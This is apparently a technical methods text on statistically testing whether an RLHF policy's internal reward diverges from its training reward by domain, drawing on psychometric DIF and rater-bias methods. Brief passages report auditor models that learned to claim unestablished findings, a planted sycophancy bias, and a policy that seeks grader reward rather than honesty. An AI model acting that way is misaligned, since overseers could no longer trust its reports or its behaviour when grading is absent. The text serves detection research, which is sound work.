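The four-domain study compares each of three domains with chat on three readouts, testing for both uniform and non-uniform DIF, for a total of 18 tests. If nothing differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 60%. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* makes the same point about exams, noting that when the DIF test flags only about 5% of the questions, a sizeable share of those flags could be false. Kim compared three corrections across four DIF methods in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*.

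The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/18 = 0.0028. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/18, the second with 0.05 × 2/18, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0028, 0.0056, 0.0083 and 0.0111, so the procedure flags three results, where Bonferroni's correction flags one. The study of benchmark languages used this procedure,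 which suits a first search across many domains because the researcher will examine each flagged result more closely anyway.

Tests on the same pairs are correlated, which makes Bonferroni's correction stricter than necessary. Stewart and colleagues avoided this by simulation. They generated 5,000 datasets with no DIF from their fitted model, ran every test on each one, and recorded the largest result. The value that only 5% of these maxima exceeded became the cutoff for all the tests. With a separate cutoff for each request, they had flagged 94 of the 398 requests. The common cutoff reduced this to 13. Chance would explain about 20 of the original 94, which suggests that some of the 81 discarded flags were real differences too small to pass the common cutoff, so 13 is not necessarily closer than 94 to the true number.

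Researchers studying rewards can do the same by simulating internal margins from the equation without c and d, using the real training margins and correlated errors for pairs that share a prompt. If that is too much work, they can create real data that should contain no DIF by splitting the chat prompts at random into two false domains. They then test for DIF between the two and repeat the process 50 or 100 times with new splits.

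Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a check of this kind, replacing the chatbots with random samples of students in 50 datasets per test. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel method was too noisy to use alone, but it flagged only 67 of 2,000 comparisons on the entrance exam and 28 of 1,100 in chemistry, about 3% each and below the 5% level they had set. The logistic method, which also required a minimum effect size, raised no false alarms on the entrance exam. In chemistry it raised slightly more than Mantel-Haenszel, nearly all of them on three questions whose results hardly correlated with the rest of the test. By analogy, if the readout barely correlates with the training margin in a domain, it is worth running this kind of check before interpreting a flag there.

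### Searching for domains that nobody named

All these tests compare domains the researcher defined. If the policy diverges only on medical questions that mention a dose, a test of all medical advice may find a small shift or none. Tree methods search for such groups. Wallin and Huang describe Rasch trees, which divide exam takers by recorded characteristics, such as age, wherever the difficulty of the questions changes. Bradley-Terry trees do the same for paired comparisons.

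An ordinary Bradley-Terry tree estimates the worth of a fixed set of objects, such as brands, that many people compare. Response pairs have no such set, because every prompt has its own responses. But the logistic equation for one domain, with a = 0 and b = 1, is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward model's scores. The tree can therefore look for groups of prompts with different values of a and b:

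1. Fit logit P = a + b × margin to all the pairs.
2. For each recorded property of the prompts, such as length, language or the presence of a number, sort the pairs by that property and test whether a or b changes along the way.
3. If the strongest change is significant after correcting for the number of properties, split the prompts at the point that improves the fit most.
4. Repeat within each part until no change is significant or the parts become too small.

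Each final group in the tree is a domain with its own a and b. The tree can split on continuous properties such as prompt length, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a cutoff in advance. It should not split on the training margin, because those splits would mostly reflect curvature in the relationship. For the same reasons as before, the tree can use internal margins instead of choices, and its tests should count prompts rather than pairs.

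A tree chooses its final groups by searching through many possible splits, which exaggerates the difference between them. The safest remedy is to grow the tree on half of the prompts and run the ordinary DIF test on the other half, using the tree's groups as the domains. Wallin and Huang also describe trees that divide the sample separately for each item. If each readout is treated as an item, a split that appears in the trees for the log-ratio, the probe and the judgements is more likely to reflect the policy than a split that appears in only one tree.

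Trees can only split on recorded properties. Mixture models instead assign each case to an unobserved class based on its pattern of results, but this makes their findings harder to trust. Wallin and Huang show that classes with different distributions of the construct but identical item behaviour fit the data exactly as well as a single class with an unusually shaped distribution, so finding two classes does not establish DIF. Different starting values can also lead to different classes. Even when a class is stable, the model doesn't describe it, so the researcher has to read its prompts to find out what they have in common.

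## Finding which criteria the two scorers weigh differently

A DIF test can show that the policy favours longer medical answers more than the training reward does, but not why. The internal reward might give more weight to completeness, or less weight to the errors that a long answer can contain. To find out which explanation is right, the researcher has to score responses on separate criteria, such as accuracy, completeness, tone and safety.

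Suppose one medical answer gives the right dose brusquely and another gives the wrong dose kindly. The reward model prefers the accurate answer and the policy prefers the kind one. The policy may have missed the error, in which case it needs better medical knowledge, or it may have detected the error but given tone more weight, in which case more knowledge will not help. Criterion scores show what each scorer detects, and weights show how much each criterion counts towards its overall preference.

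### Getting criterion scores

Some reward models have a separate output for each criterion. Others are chat models that can answer a question about each criterion, and the policy can answer the same questions. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, by Longwei Cong and colleagues, the prompt for judging a news summary contains the article, the summary and a description of one criterion, and the judge replies with a number from 1 to 5.

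Putting each criterion in its own prompt is safer than combining them. In *Rating the Raters*, Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol had language models answer ten questions about a social media comment in one prompt, from its general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The effect was significant for four of the nine models, and for GPT-OSS 120B the reversal nearly halved the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer. Asking each question in a separate prompt only slightly changed how readily most models chose more hateful answers, but it multiplied those odds by about 1.9 for MiniMax M2.5.

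Using a separate prompt for each criterion may also give better overall scores. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cite essay-scoring research in which averaging separate trait scores worked better than using a single basic prompt.

The policy's answers show only what it judges when asked. A probe for each criterion, trained on human labels, provides a second set of scores. If the reward model has only one output, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on its activations. Neither probe can show that the criterion affects the reward.

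### When a scorer gives only one number

The log-ratio and many reward models return one number per response. The researcher can still estimate the weights by getting criterion labels from people, or from a language model unrelated to either scorer, and fitting this equation to each scorer in each domain:

margin = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × tone + w₄ × safety + noise

Here each criterion stands for the difference between the two responses' labels. The table gives invented weights for two domains.

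| Criterion | Chat: training | Chat: internal | Medical: training | Medical: internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose one response in a pair is a point more accurate and a point less safe than the other. In chat, its training margin is 0.6 and its internal margin is 0.5. In medical advice, its training margin is still 0.6 but its internal margin is −0.5, so the two scorers rank the responses in opposite orders.

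The weights are hard to estimate if the criteria are correlated, as accuracy and completeness often are, though pairs in which an editor has changed only one criterion help. Errors in the labels also shrink the estimated weights. If annotators struggle to tell which medical answer is accurate, accuracy in medical advice will seem to matter less for both scorers. Comparing the two scorers within a domain is therefore safer than comparing one scorer's weights across domains.

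Even with perfect labels, a single number cannot show whether a scorer missed an error or gave it little weight. But it can be enough to trace a gap to its source, as in one example from automated essay scoring. In *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) built a simple program that scored written answers by the pairs of adjacent letters they contained. On one question, marked on a four-point scale, replacing human marks with the program's scores gave Asian students a 0.22-point advantage over American Indian and Alaska Native students.

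Johnson and McCaffrey estimated how much more often one group used each letter pair in answers that humans judged equal in quality, then multiplied this difference by the program's weight for the pair. Four of the five largest contributions came from words in the question, such as "persuasive", which Asian students repeated more often. The same calculation with criteria in place of letter pairs would show how much each criterion contributes to a domain's shift.

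### The many-facet Rasch model

If several scorers rate the same responses on several criteria, a many-facet Rasch model can separate the quality of the response from the habits of the scorer. It has one equation for each step up the rating scale. For the step from 3 to 4, the equation is

log(P₄ / P₃) = θ − δ − α − τ₄

P₄ and P₃ are the probabilities that the scorer gives a 4 or a 3. The other terms are

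- θ (theta), the quality of the response;
- δ (delta), the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if few responses get good ratings on it;
- α (alpha), the severity of the scorer;
- τ₄ (tau), the threshold for this step, which is high if scorers are reluctant to go from 3 to 4.

Suppose the quality is 1.5, the difficulty 0.4, the severity 0.3 and the threshold 0.2. The log-odds are then 0.6, so when the scorer gives a 3 or a 4, it gives a 4 about 65% of the time. A scorer with a severity of 0.9 would give 3s and 4s equally often.

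This basic model assumes that a severe scorer is equally severe on every criterion and in every domain. Two more terms relax that assumption:

log(P₄ / P₃) = θ − δ − α − τ₄ − μ − β

The scorer-by-criterion interaction μ (mu) is a scorer's extra severity on one criterion. If the policy has a μ of 0.6 for accuracy, its log-odds in the example fall from 0.6 to 0 on accuracy and stay the same on the other criteria. The scorer-by-domain interaction β is a scorer's extra severity in one domain, across all criteria. This β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Psychometricians call both effects differential rater functioning.

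The model needs a third interaction to represent a policy that is stricter about accuracy only in medical advice, because neither of the other two terms can. This interaction has a separate value for every combination of scorer, criterion and domain. With four of each, there are 64 combinations, so the researcher needs many responses and a correction for multiple tests.

### Nine language models on a human scale

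Sachdeva and Boudol applied this model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered the ten questions about 50,070 comments. The human answers determine a hatefulness score for each comment and a difficulty for each question. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the language models' answers alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The milder questions, about respect and insults, were spaced similarly on both scales. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale, because a comment had to be more extreme before the models rated it as meeting these descriptions.

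Next, they placed the language models on the human scale by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at their human values. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more inclined to rate a comment as hateful. This difference varied by question: when they added an interaction between model and question, 30 of the 90 interactions were significant. All nine models were especially inclined to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less inclined to do so on the three most severe questions.

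Two comments suggest a reason. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language, and about 65% of people but only 22% of the language models found it dehumanising. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of each group found it violent, but 75% of people and 11% of the models thought it advocated mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do and apply the general label more broadly.

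A separate analysis added an interaction between the model and the group a comment targeted. Of the 126 interactions (nine models by 14 groups), 82 were significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely than expected to do so for comments about gay people.

The paper does not state the significance cutoff behind these counts, but its figures mark results with p < 0.1. Even at that cutoff, chance would produce only about 9 significant results among the 90 interactions and 13 among the 126, and joint tests of each set left almost no doubt that some were real. The individual question effects are less certain because they come from only 70 comments. The group effects could reflect bias in the language model or in the human answers used to score the comments. If people underrate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims,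 an unbiased language model would show the same interaction.

### What carries over to reward scores

The high rank correlation is a reason for caution when comparing rewards, because two scorers can rank responses alike while applying individual criteria differently. The method of separating the scorer, the criterion and the domain also applies to rewards, but several details do not.

Most importantly, severity and its interactions with criterion and domain cancel out of margins. Sachdeva and Boudol's group effects would matter in a comparison because the targeted group is a property of the comment and can differ between two comments. The closest equivalent for rewards is a property of the response, such as caution or length. The researcher can include an interaction between the scorer and that property, then check whether that interaction differs between domains.

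A change in weight differs from a change in severity. If accuracy has half its usual weight in the internal reward, accurate responses lose part of their advantage and inaccurate ones lose part of their penalty. The Rasch model has no term for this because it assumes every scorer is equally sensitive to quality, so the change shows up as poor fit. To estimate it, the researcher needs a model with separate loadings or the regression on criterion labels.

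The hate speech questions were also designed as steps along one line, from mild disrespect to genocide, but accuracy, tone and safety are different qualities, and a response can be high on one and low on another. A single quality score would make ordinary trade-offs between them look like errors by the scorers, so it is better to give each criterion its own quality term, with several scorers for each.

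Sachdeva and Boudol placed the language models on a scale set by thousands of people. Two rewards have no such outside standard, so the severity of one is only meaningful relative to the other. Rewards are also continuous, so a linear model without thresholds fits them more naturally than one that divides the scores into five bands.

### When a new scorer changes the gap between groups

Test developers who replace human markers with software need to know whether the switch changes the score gaps between groups of students. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) examines how to detect such bias. A common check puts human and machine scores on the same scale, then compares their averages for each group. A difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations is a cause for concern.

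In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) show that a scorer with no information about the groups can fail this check. They simulated machine scores for a test of spoken English by adding random noise to the human scores. The simulated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, but were 0.13 standard deviations too low for German speakers and 0.11 too high for Japanese speakers.

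Noise causes this by pulling every group towards the average. With a correlation of 0.83, standardised machine scores keep 83% of each group's distance from the overall mean. German speakers were about 0.78 standard deviations above that mean, so they lost 0.13 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.78). When Loukina and colleagues used samples with the same distribution of human scores in each language, the differences fell below 0.02. Their alternative measure compares groups at the same human score.

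Johnson and McCaffrey go further and allow for errors in the human scores. Their model predicts the machine score from the true human score, which they estimate by having a second person mark some of the answers. They then test whether the intercept, slope and noise are equal in every group. All three questions they studied failed this test, but on two of them, with about 18,500 answers each, the largest gap between groups was under 0.06 points on a three-point scale.

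*Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments* (Hait, 2026) describes a test for individual exam questions, which here would be individual criteria. The test is part of the R package aiDIF and compares four intercepts, one for each combination of scorer and group. For rewards, an intercept could be the log-odds that a scorer rates the more cautious response higher on safety when the pair is at zero on the overall scale.

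| | Chat | Medical advice | Gap between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Policy | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Change from training reward to policy | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.5** |

Both scorers favour the cautious response more strongly in medical advice, which may be appropriate. But the gap between the domains is 0.3 for the training reward and 0.8 for the policy, so the difference of differences is 0.5. Subtracting down the columns first gives the same result, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the policy had favoured caution by 0.1 more than the training reward in both domains, the result would have been zero. Unlike a DIF test that matches on the training margin, this test doesn't treat either scorer as the standard.

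### Putting the intercepts on one scale

The subtraction is valid only if all four intercepts share a zero point. Software normally estimates each combination of scorer and group separately and sets zero at that group's average. This makes the subtraction invalid if the groups have different averages and the scorers have different slopes.

Suppose medical pairs average 0.5 standard deviations higher than chat pairs on the overall scale, and neither scorer is biased. If zero is set at each domain's average, the intercept for medical advice includes 0.5 times the slope. If the slope is 1 for the training reward and 0.8 for the policy, the gap between domains is 0.5 for the training reward and 0.4 for the policy. The test then gives a difference of −0.1 on every criterion, although the two scorers differ only in slope. The German speakers in Loukina and colleagues' study lost points for the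 same reason.

Hait simulated this case, with machine slopes at 0.8 times the human ones and groups half a standard deviation apart. Without a correction, the test rejected a true null hypothesis about 16% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. A linked version of the test kept this rate at the nominal level. It uses robust scaling to estimate the offset that most items share, then subtracts that offset. If the raw results for four criteria are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4, the offset is −0.1 and the linked results are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5.

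Linking, like anchoring in a DIF test, hides any change that affects all criteria equally. It also relies on most criteria being unchanged, which is a strong assumption when there are only four. Finally, it corrects the offset properly only if the slopes are similar across criteria.

Unequal slopes are common when machines mark essays. On two of the writing tests that Casabianca and colleagues studied, when the human score was 1, 2 or 3, GPT-4's median score was one point higher, and when the human score was 6, it was one point lower. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a study of psychology essays in which machines also marked weak work more leniently than instructors did and strong work more harshly. Incomplete training can also flatten a policy's slope, so researchers should use the linked test for rewards unless they have already put the scores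 on a common scale.

### Scoring the same responses twice

The reward model and the policy score the same pairs. If a sample happens to contain unusually good cautious answers, both scorers' intercepts will be too high, and much of that error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. A paired analysis takes this into account:

variance = sum of the four variances − 2 × covariance in chat − 2 × covariance in medical advice

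Each covariance is between the two scorers' intercepts in the same domain. Suppose each intercept has a standard error of 0.15. If the researcher treats all four intercepts as independent, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.30 and is not significant. If the two scorers' errors correlate at 0.8 within each domain, the standard error is 0.13, and the difference is 3.7 standard errors from zero. Ignoring the pairing can therefore make the researcher miss a real change, but it doesn't create false ones.

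To estimate the covariances, Hait resamples the students at least 200 times, each time refitting both scorers' models to the same sample. For rewards, the researcher should resample whole prompts.

An ordinary DIF test for each scorer is simpler, but it skips this work. Casabianca and colleagues suggest testing human scores for DIF, then machine scores, and comparing the results. Testing only the machine scores cannot show whether the gap between groups would be different with human markers. This limits the result in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (2022), which found no significant DIF by gender or race in machine scores for one speaking question.

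Comparing two lists of flags can also mislead. Suppose the gap between chat and medical advice is 0.38 for the training reward and 0.45 for the policy, each with a standard error of 0.21. Only the policy's gap is significant at the 5% level. The earlier aiDIF package guide, *Introduction to aiDIF* (2026), labels this result "introduced", meaning that machine scoring has created DIF that was absent before. But the two gaps differ by only 0.07, about half the standard error of their difference in a paired test.

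The labels can also miss a change. If the gaps are 0.5 and 1.0, both are significant, so the label is "stable" even though the gap has doubled. Hait's newer manual says the labels are only descriptive and recommends the difference-of-differences test for deciding whether anything changed.

Narrow domains may have too few prompts for any of these tests to be precise. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a fairness test for automated scores that is more robust to small samples.

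### Cases that are hard to judge

Two scorers can also agree on quality but have trouble with different cases. Cong and colleagues compared eight people with 17 language models, of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group's ratings and calculated how far each rating was from the Rasch model's prediction. A summary's residual hardness on a criterion is the average size of these errors. If the Rasch model predicts 4.2 for each of three judges and they give 4, 5 and 2, the errors are 0.2, 0.8 and 2.2, and the hardness is about 1.07.

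The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values correlated at only 0.09. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. The hardness correlation was still only 0.12 when they let each judge's severity vary by criterion.

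These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each human hardness value averages only eight errors, or three for the experts, so noise alone would keep the correlation down. The results by criterion are more convincing because they average over all 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its hardness was above the group's median. On consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), 75% of cases were hard for the language models and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the language models and 57% for people.

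Hardness can be high even when the judges agree with each other. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality score for all four criteria. If most language models give a well-written but inaccurate summary a low rating for consistency, they can agree perfectly and still be far from the rating the Rasch model predicts. In line with this, hardness was much more closely related to disagreement among people than to disagreement among language models.

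For rewards, the researcher should keep the sign of each error as well as its size. Large errors in the same direction across all the readouts suggest that a preference shared by the readouts is missing from the model, rather than that the pairs are hard to score.

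## Confirming a flagged domain and finding the cause

A flag can come from chance, a programming error, a faulty readout or a real difference between the two rewards. The easiest way to start ruling these out is to run the whole procedure on an artificial policy that follows the training reward exactly, for which the tests should flag almost nothing.

### An artificial policy with no divergence

A few lines of code can compute the optimal policy over a fixed set of candidates, although it can't be computed over all possible responses. For each prompt, the researcher multiplies each candidate's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides each result by their total so the shares add to one. The table does this for three candidates, with β set to 1.

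| Response | Reference share | Training reward | Share × exp(r/β) | New share | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Each log-ratio is 1.03 below the training reward, so the margins match exactly and the regression should return a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 in every domain. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake, such as a reversed sign, the wrong reference checkpoint or an unintended division by length.

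Real readouts are noisy, so the researcher next adds a random error to each response's log-ratio, using paraphrase scores to estimate how large the errors should be in each domain. The errors should be added to responses, not pairs, because two pairs that share a response also share its error. The researcher then repeats the analysis with new errors and resampled prompts, and counts the false alarms. This takes about 1,000 runs. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the observed rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4% in 1,000 runs, but between about 1% and 9% in 100.

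Another useful check is to build an artificial policy that follows a copy of the reward model, trained on the same data with a different random seed, while the tests still match on the original. This policy reflects what can be learned from the data but none of the original's quirks. If the tests also flag medical advice for this policy, a similar flag for the real policy may mean only that the real policy did not learn those quirks.

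### Planting a difference

A procedure that never flags anything would also pass these checks, so the researcher should plant a difference and see how often the tests detect it. A simple choice is a length bonus in one domain, such as medical advice, where the artificial policy follows r plus 0.1 for every 100 tokens. It still follows r everywhere else. If the two responses in a medical pair differ by 200 tokens on average, the bonus raises the average margin of the longer response over the shorter one by 0.2.

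The next table gives the detection rates that standard formulas predict for the four-domain study. It assumes that each domain has the equivalent of 810 independent pairs, that the errors around the line have a standard deviation of 1, and that training margins average about zero.

| Planted shift | Found by one test at the 5% level | Found after Bonferroni's correction for 18 tests |
|---|---|---|
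| 0 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 52% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.30 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If the simulated rates are much lower than these, the real errors are probably larger or more closely related than the researcher assumed. The estimated shift should also have the right sign and be close to 0.2. A flag in coding counts as a false alarm.

Other planted differences test other parts of the procedure. Halving the training reward in one domain should change only the slope. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to a tenth of the medical prompts is a good test of whether a tree search can find a small group of prompts, because it shifts the medical average by only 0.05, which the corrected test would detect only 2% of the time.

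The researcher should report the false-alarm rate for each test and for the whole set, the detection rate for each size of planted difference, and the number of runs. It is also useful to report the smallest shift that the procedure finds in 80% of runs, so readers can judge how large a shift an unflagged domain could still contain. That shift would be about 0.19 in the table's last column.

Anyone who adjusts a procedure to find planted differences should also keep testing it on cases without any. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward was simply for finding a planted behaviour, the auditors learned to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang had to include target models without planted behaviours in the auditors' training to keep false positives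 rare. A researcher who keeps changing cutoffs or anchors until the planted bonus appears could similarly end up with a procedure that reports differences where none exist.

An artificial policy is only a list of probabilities, so the researcher can use it to test the log-ratio and the statistics but not a probe or the policy's own judgements. To test those, the researcher has to train a real policy on the reward with the bonus, then apply every readout to it.

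### Repeating the test

If a domain is still flagged after the procedure passes these checks, the researcher should repeat the test on new prompts. The repeat tests one hypothesis with a predicted direction, so it needs no correction for 18 tests.

A flagged domain will usually show a smaller shift when retested. The corrected test in the table flags a domain only when its estimated shift is at least 0.15. If the true shift is 0.10, the estimates that pass average about 0.175. A researcher who planned for a shift of 0.175 would collect about 250 new prompts per domain to have a 90% chance of confirming it, but a true shift of 0.10 requires about 780 for the same chance.

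The new prompts should also be measured with a different readout from the one that raised the flag. If the log-ratio raised the flag, a probe with external labels is a good choice because it does not depend on token probabilities.

Repeating the RLHF run with other random seeds helps identify the cause of a shift. If the shift appears in only one of four policies, it is still real for that policy and matters to anyone deploying it, but the reward model and prompts can't be the whole explanation because all four runs shared them. If it appears in all four, the cause is probably the reward, the data or the training method. When full runs are too expensive, repeating the runs on a smaller model can give some indication. Checkpoints from the same run can't replace separate runs, because they share any chance events from early in training.

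### What the pattern suggests

| Pattern in the flagged domain | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The slope is flatter, and no attribute of the responses helps predict the internal margin | Too little training on such prompts | Train longer on prompts from the domain and see whether the slope rises |
| The slope is normal, but the margin shifts towards one type of response | A preference for that type of response | Edit the attribute that defines the type |
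| The readouts agree with each other, but their shared factor correlates weakly with the training factor | A different construct | Compare the weights on separate criteria |
| Only one readout differs | A fault in that readout | Use paraphrases, pairs of equal length and pairs with known answers |
| The policy matches retrained copies of the reward model but not the original | A quirk of the original that the policy did not learn | Match on the average of the copies |

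These are starting points, since one pattern can have several causes. A noisy training margin also flattens the slope, and so does a readout that levels off for large margins. Checkpoints can help determine whether too little training is the cause. If the slope in medical advice was 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at four evenly spaced checkpoints, it was still rising when training stopped, and more training would probably have raised it further. If it reached 0.4 at the second checkpoint and stayed there, too little training is a poor explanation.

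Causes can also occur together. A policy with little medical training might have a flat slope and also keep a preference for long answers that it learned in another domain.

### Adding attributes to the regression

When a shift depends on the type of response, the researcher can add likely attributes to the regression:

internal margin = b × training margin + c₁ × length + c₂ × confidence + c₃ × agreement + c₄ × refusal + noise

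As with the criterion labels, each attribute is measured as the difference between the two responses. "Agreement" means agreeing with the user. Every coefficient can differ between the flagged domain and chat. If c₃ is the only one that clearly does, agreement is the most likely cause.

Attributes should enter the regression together because they are often correlated in responses. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But when the researchers asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, taking the poster's side had no reliable connection with length.

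Such a link can make one preference look like another. Suppose the internal reward subtracts 0.6 from any medical answer that agrees with the user and ignores length. If the agreeing answer is the shorter one in 70% of pairs, the longer answer gains 0.6 in those pairs and loses 0.6 in the rest. The average shift towards longer answers is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24. A regression on length alone would make the policy seem to favour long answers. Adding agreement to the regression removes this false effect if the agreement labels are accurate, but part of it would remain if they are noisy.

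When the list of attributes is long, or when using a tree search, it is best to choose the suspected causes on half of the prompts and test them on the other half. Even then, an attribute may only be a proxy for something that nobody labelled.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Editing a response to change one attribute can show whether that attribute itself affects the score, provided the edit leaves alone everything the attribute does not affect. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a reward model counterfactually invariant to an attribute if its score would stay the same under any such change. They point out that these counterfactuals are hard to produce. For instance, cutting a response from 100 words to 50 nearly always removes some content too.

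Because of this difficulty, Wang and colleagues train the reward model so that its outputs are statistically independent of the attribute. They acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. The same is true of a regression coefficient of zero, because the reward model could score longer responses higher on some prompts and lower on others, and the two effects could average to zero.

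A response's agreement with the user is easier to edit than its length. Wang and colleagues created a known bias by taking prompts in which the user proposes an answer and adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. A researcher can add the same sentence to medical answers where it fits, and score each answer with and without it.

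An unnatural edit can lower the log-ratio whatever it says, but editing in both directions separates this cost from the effect of agreement. Suppose adding the sentence raises the internal reward by 0.3, and removing it from answers that already had it lowers the reward by 0.7. If every edit costs the same amount, then

- Effect of agreement: (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5
- Cost of any edit: (0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.2

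The researcher should score the same edits with the reward model and repeat both measurements in chat. If agreement adds 0.1 to the training reward in both domains and 0.1 to the internal reward in chat, then 0.4 of its effect on the internal reward in medicine is specific to the policy in that domain.

To test confidence, an editor can replace "this may help" with "this will help". To test length, the editor can add sentences that restate a point, though repetition may also make the answer worse. A small edit can't turn an answer into a refusal, so it is better to compare several refusals with several answers of similar length and tone. Someone who has not seen the scores should check each edited response for changes in other attributes.

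### Fixing one bias can create another

Once a researcher knows that the policy favours long answers, an obvious remedy is to penalise length and retrain. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies per value, each with a different seed.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
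|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so anyone checking only that test and response length would have considered the penalty a success. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

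Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length is correlated with other features that the reward model favours, so when the reward for length is removed, training reinforces those features more strongly. A shorter response also has less room for hedging. It is less clear from the experiment why accuracy fell. The policy may have become more confident and less careful, or it may have had less space to work out an answer.

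They also tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four state-of-the-art models now favoured shorter ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer ones. The corrected rewards were therefore still biased by length, in opposite directions on the two kinds of prompt, even though the pooled correlation was near zero. Selecting responses with the corrected reward also lowered performance in some cases.

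Such failures could be common in published work without anyone noticing. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing reward biases, and none reported enough to show that its method had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

After any fix, the researcher should rerun every test in every domain, including those that passed before, on responses from the new policy. The tests can still miss overconfidence because the training reward has changed too. If the new policy's internal reward matches the penalised reward perfectly, the tests will flag nothing, however overconfident the policy is.

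To catch this, the researcher must compare the new policy's responses with the old policy's. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the researcher can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the change in true quality and the change in the average of every other unwanted feature. If quality rises and no other feature changes, the fix worked. If quality falls and another feature changes, the bias has probably shifted to that feature. If quality falls and no other feature changes, the fix went too far. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the true quality and has listed the right features. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and testing the corrected reward with at least two different reference models.

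### Rewards that agree on every sampled prompt

All these methods need at least one prompt on which the competing explanations predict different scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stays there, "collect the coin" and "run right" give the same score to everything the agent does. Telling them apart requires levels with the coin somewhere else, because the scores will still match if we split the existing levels by colour, difficulty or length, or collect more data of the same kind.

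The equivalent for language models is a policy that gives honest medical answers, either because it values honesty or because it produces whatever it expects the grader to reward. A grader is any automated process that scores responses, including a reward model. If the grader rewards honesty on every sampled prompt, both explanations predict the same margins, the same factor correlation and no DIF in any domain. But they predict different behaviour if the grader is wrong or absent.

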